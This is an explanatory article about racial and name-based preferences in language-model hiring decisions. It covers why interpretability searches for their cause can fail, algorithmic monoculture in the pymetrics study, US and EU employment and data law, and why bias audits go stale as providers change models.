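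The replay shows that the preference has a cause, but doesn't identify one that a person could use. It is still valuable because it makes experiments possible, such as a name swap, which is a replay with only the name changed.

### Five reasons a search can fail

An interpretable cause may exist but not have been found yet, or many small contributions may add up to the preference. Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The cause may be a feature people have no concept for, or the software may be turning a near-tie into a fixed choice. Different evidence would identify each of these possibilities.

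The most ordinary possibility is that an interpretable cause exists but the search hasn't found it yet. Only a later, successful search can show this conclusively, but researchers can test their method by planting biases with known causes and measuring how many it finds. Suppose a method finds 85 per cent of planted biases, and a team starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a cause of that kind exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 13 per cent. This assumes that real causes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic.

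If a preference of 0.41 is the sum of many small contributions, researchers might name every one without finding any that matters much. To test for this, they could pick a random half of the network's components, replace their activations with the average over both versions of the prompt, and repeat with other random halves. If a single component produces the whole preference, each replacement removes either all of it or none. If 100 equal contributions add up without interacting, each replacement removes about half of the preference, typically within 5 percentage points.

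Several explanations can also fit a model's choices equally well, as happens with circuits. If all the Black names in a test are rarer than the white ones, race and frequency predict the same choices. The researchers then need prompts for which the two explanations predict different choices, such as ones with rare white names and common Black ones. If nobody can construct such a prompt, both explanations predict the model's answers equally well.

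If a feature matched no human concept, researchers would have a direction in activation space that predicts the choice and changes it on new prompts, but people who studied examples couldn't say what it represented. To test this, a team could show volunteers 20 names that score high on the direction and 20 that score low, then ask them to sort new names. If the direction predicts the model's choices 80 per cent of the time and the volunteers do no better than chance, the feature is real but unfamiliar to people. If the volunteers improve with practice, people may only lack a name for it.

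When a model is nearly tied between two groups, there is hardly any preference to explain, even if it gives the same answer every time at temperature zero. The evidence for a near-tie would be log-odds that are close to zero, change sign after irrelevant edits, and average out over many names and wordings. Answers that look fixed often change after such edits. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested four models on 4,442 families of opinion questions. Depending on the model, 36 to 78 per cent of the families produced a biased answer when asked directly, but only about a quarter of those biases survived reframing. The rest were not necessarily near-ties, since rewording can also change a strong preference.

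An advantage of 0.41 that persists across names, orders and wordings isn't a near-tie of this kind. The other four possibilities remain open, and more than one could be true.

### Is an unexplained preference arbitrary?

In one philosophical argument about automated decisions, a selection method is arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a firm chooses accountants by the colour of their shoelaces. The argument relies on this definition because two other meanings of "arbitrary", unpredictable and unconstrained by rules, don't fit. A model with fixed settings gives the same answer each time, and the network applies the same weights to everyone.

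According to this argument, a single arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the person it excludes, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. The firm treats like cases alike, since it applies its shoelace rule consistently. An applicant who calls the rule a bad one is only repeating that it serves the firm poorly. The applicant has a better complaint if the firm advertised other criteria, because it then broke a promise.

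Racial discrimination is wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. It wrongs an applicant even when race correlates with something the employer wants, so that using it isn't arbitrary. If the preference for Olson follows race, it is wrong whether or not anyone can explain how the network produces it. The preference for Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris is a clearer example of arbitrariness, because both names suggest the same group.

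An arbitrary preference matters more when many firms use the same model. Suppose 20 firms use one model at temperature zero to compare Harris with an equally qualified Taylor, and only the names affect the answer. If the model prefers Taylor, Harris loses all 20 times. If each firm tossed a coin instead, Harris would have about a one-in-a-million chance of losing every time. Exclusion from a large part of the job market does serious harm and needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. One proposed remedy is to choose at random, for each decision, among several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes.

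The argument is persuasive when we know that a preference is arbitrary, but we can't assume that an unexplained one is. A surname can be a proxy for ethnicity or class, and someone who doesn't know why a model prefers Taylor can't rule that out. Finding the cause matters because it would be one way to check for discrimination.

### Four million applications

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that decision systems with shared components will reject the same people more often. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022.

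Pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model (not a language model) to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were rated "do not recommend", which usually meant rejection.

The researchers applied the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which flags a group if its selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9 per cent of Black applicants' applications.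 For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 and 14.7 per cent.

The games contain no names, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. Researchers had 939 applicants run through 495 of the models, which produced about 465,000 decisions. The models are deterministic, so each decision could be replayed exactly, but Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

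These disparities aren't necessarily group preferences in the sense used for the accountants, because nobody can change only the race of a person who has already played the games and hold everything else equal. The study also didn't test whether the games measure anything the jobs require.

The same people tended to fail repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If decisions were independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would get none. The excess was also clear against the study's more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate. None of the 939 applicants failed with every model, but an applicant would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

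Some excess would occur with any competent assessors, since independent experts also tend to agree about weak candidates. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which 108 large companies' decisions on 83,000 invented résumés looked independent. But the experimenters had made those résumés about equally appealing, so there were few differences in quality for the companies to agree about.

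*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. That is true of one round of hiring, but over several rounds a shared rule could reject the same ten people each time, while varied methods would spread the rejections more widely.

### What US law requires

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act doesn't require employers to explain how their software works, but it prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to the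 Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Congress wrote the disparate impact rule into the statute in 1991.

A name swap can provide evidence of causation in a disparate treatment case, even if it doesn't reveal the mechanism. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described testing for causation by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. Intent is harder to establish because software has none in the ordinary sense. An employer who discovers a racial preference and keeps using the model is probably at greater legal risk than one who never knew, but how courts will treat such cases is unsettled.

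A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. An applicant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice, so applicants don't have to find the bias inside the network.

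Failing to find a cause may be a bigger problem for the employer, who has to justify the practice. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. An employer might show that a tool predicts job performance overall, but a preference for one name over another among equally qualified accountants doesn't measure anything the job requires.

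The four-fifths rule could miss that preference. With an advantage of 0.41 and no position effect, the model chooses Olson 60 per cent of the time and Jefferson 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.67. With the position effect from the worked example, the shares are 55 and 45 per cent, a ratio of 0.82, which passes. At temperature zero the ratio is 1, because the model always chooses the first candidate.

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has largely stopped. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close all disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month, and that it has cut the jobs of many statisticians who worked on such claims. JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* explains that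 complaints also alleging intentional discrimination can continue only on that basis.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. It said the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC also plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

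Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how employers now have to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping isn't clearly safer. The National Law Review notes that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. Some local rules also still require testing, such as New York City's requirement for an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out, however, that the city's guidance lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities in individual jobs.

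### What EU law requires

EU law comes closer to giving people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret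 must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

In effect, the court rejected a replay as an explanation and allowed for something close to a name swap. It is less clear what a company must do if it can't identify the principles its model applies, though an honest counterfactual may be the best it can offer. These GDPR rules may not apply if a recruiter genuinely reviews the recommendation before deciding.

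Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including hiring tools, where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It can apply even when a person has the final say. The explanation doesn't have to describe the network's internal mechanism.

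The Act's main duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027 either, because it depends on the high-risk category, but the GDPR rights already apply.

### Acting without a cause

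An employer can reduce a preference without explaining it. The first step is to measure the log-odds on the employer's own prompts, with many names and in both orders. Averaging over the orders can remove the position effect but not the group preference. Hiding names, pronouns and other group cues removes their direct influence. Disparities can still remain, because colleges and clubs also suggest a person's group, and the pymetrics disparities arose without any such cues.

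The firm could also draw lots whenever the balanced log-odds are within 0.5 of zero. Olson's advantage of 0.41 would then no longer decide between equally qualified candidates, but it would still matter in other cases. If better qualifications are worth 0.8, a better-qualified Olson would lead by 1.21 and get the job, while a better-qualified Jefferson would lead by only 0.39 and enter the lottery.

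Corrections that depend on the applicant's group are legally riskier. Title VII prohibits adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex, which could rule out editing a model's activations for one group only. Retraining may not remove the most persistent biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, further training took 4.5 percentage points off the biases that survive reframing and 10.3 off the others.

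Whatever the firm does, it should monitor the results for each job separately.

### An audit with no known expiry date

Without knowing what causes a preference, we can't say which changes to a model will alter it. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini tested how long an audit stays accurate. Models received a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, collecting 248,400 decisions in total.

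One model, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name a year later. The prompts were identical, with 5,400 decisions each time. These are some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
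| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of all nine measured effects gave good but not conclusive evidence that the pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005). The test doesn't show which effects changed, and no single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated the 36 names, rather than the individual decisions, as the sample. With so few names, the joint test can also produce false positives too often.

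The mechanism is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or replaced the model behind the name, and the 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities also rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the service reported the same model throughout. Facchini ran each of these tests only once, so the increase could be ordinary variation between runs.

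The preference for elite universities, which doesn't involve a protected group and which an investor might defend, appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch, across five providers. It shows that a bias can persist while its form changes. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from these universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

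Customers may get little warning of such changes. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. OpenAI says it gives six months' notice before retiring a model like GPT-4.1, but it gave three. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It disclosed the redirection in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

Facchini recommends using fixed versions where they exist, recording which model answered each request, keeping the exact prompts, and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces a change. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), which compared ten models, also recommends continuing audits that cover several vendors. Since some changes come without an announcement, auditors also need to run large checks regularly. Even with 5,400 decisions per run, the smallest change Facchini's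 design could reliably detect was about 0.10 standard deviations for the gender effect and about 0.16 for the effects of a founder's origin.
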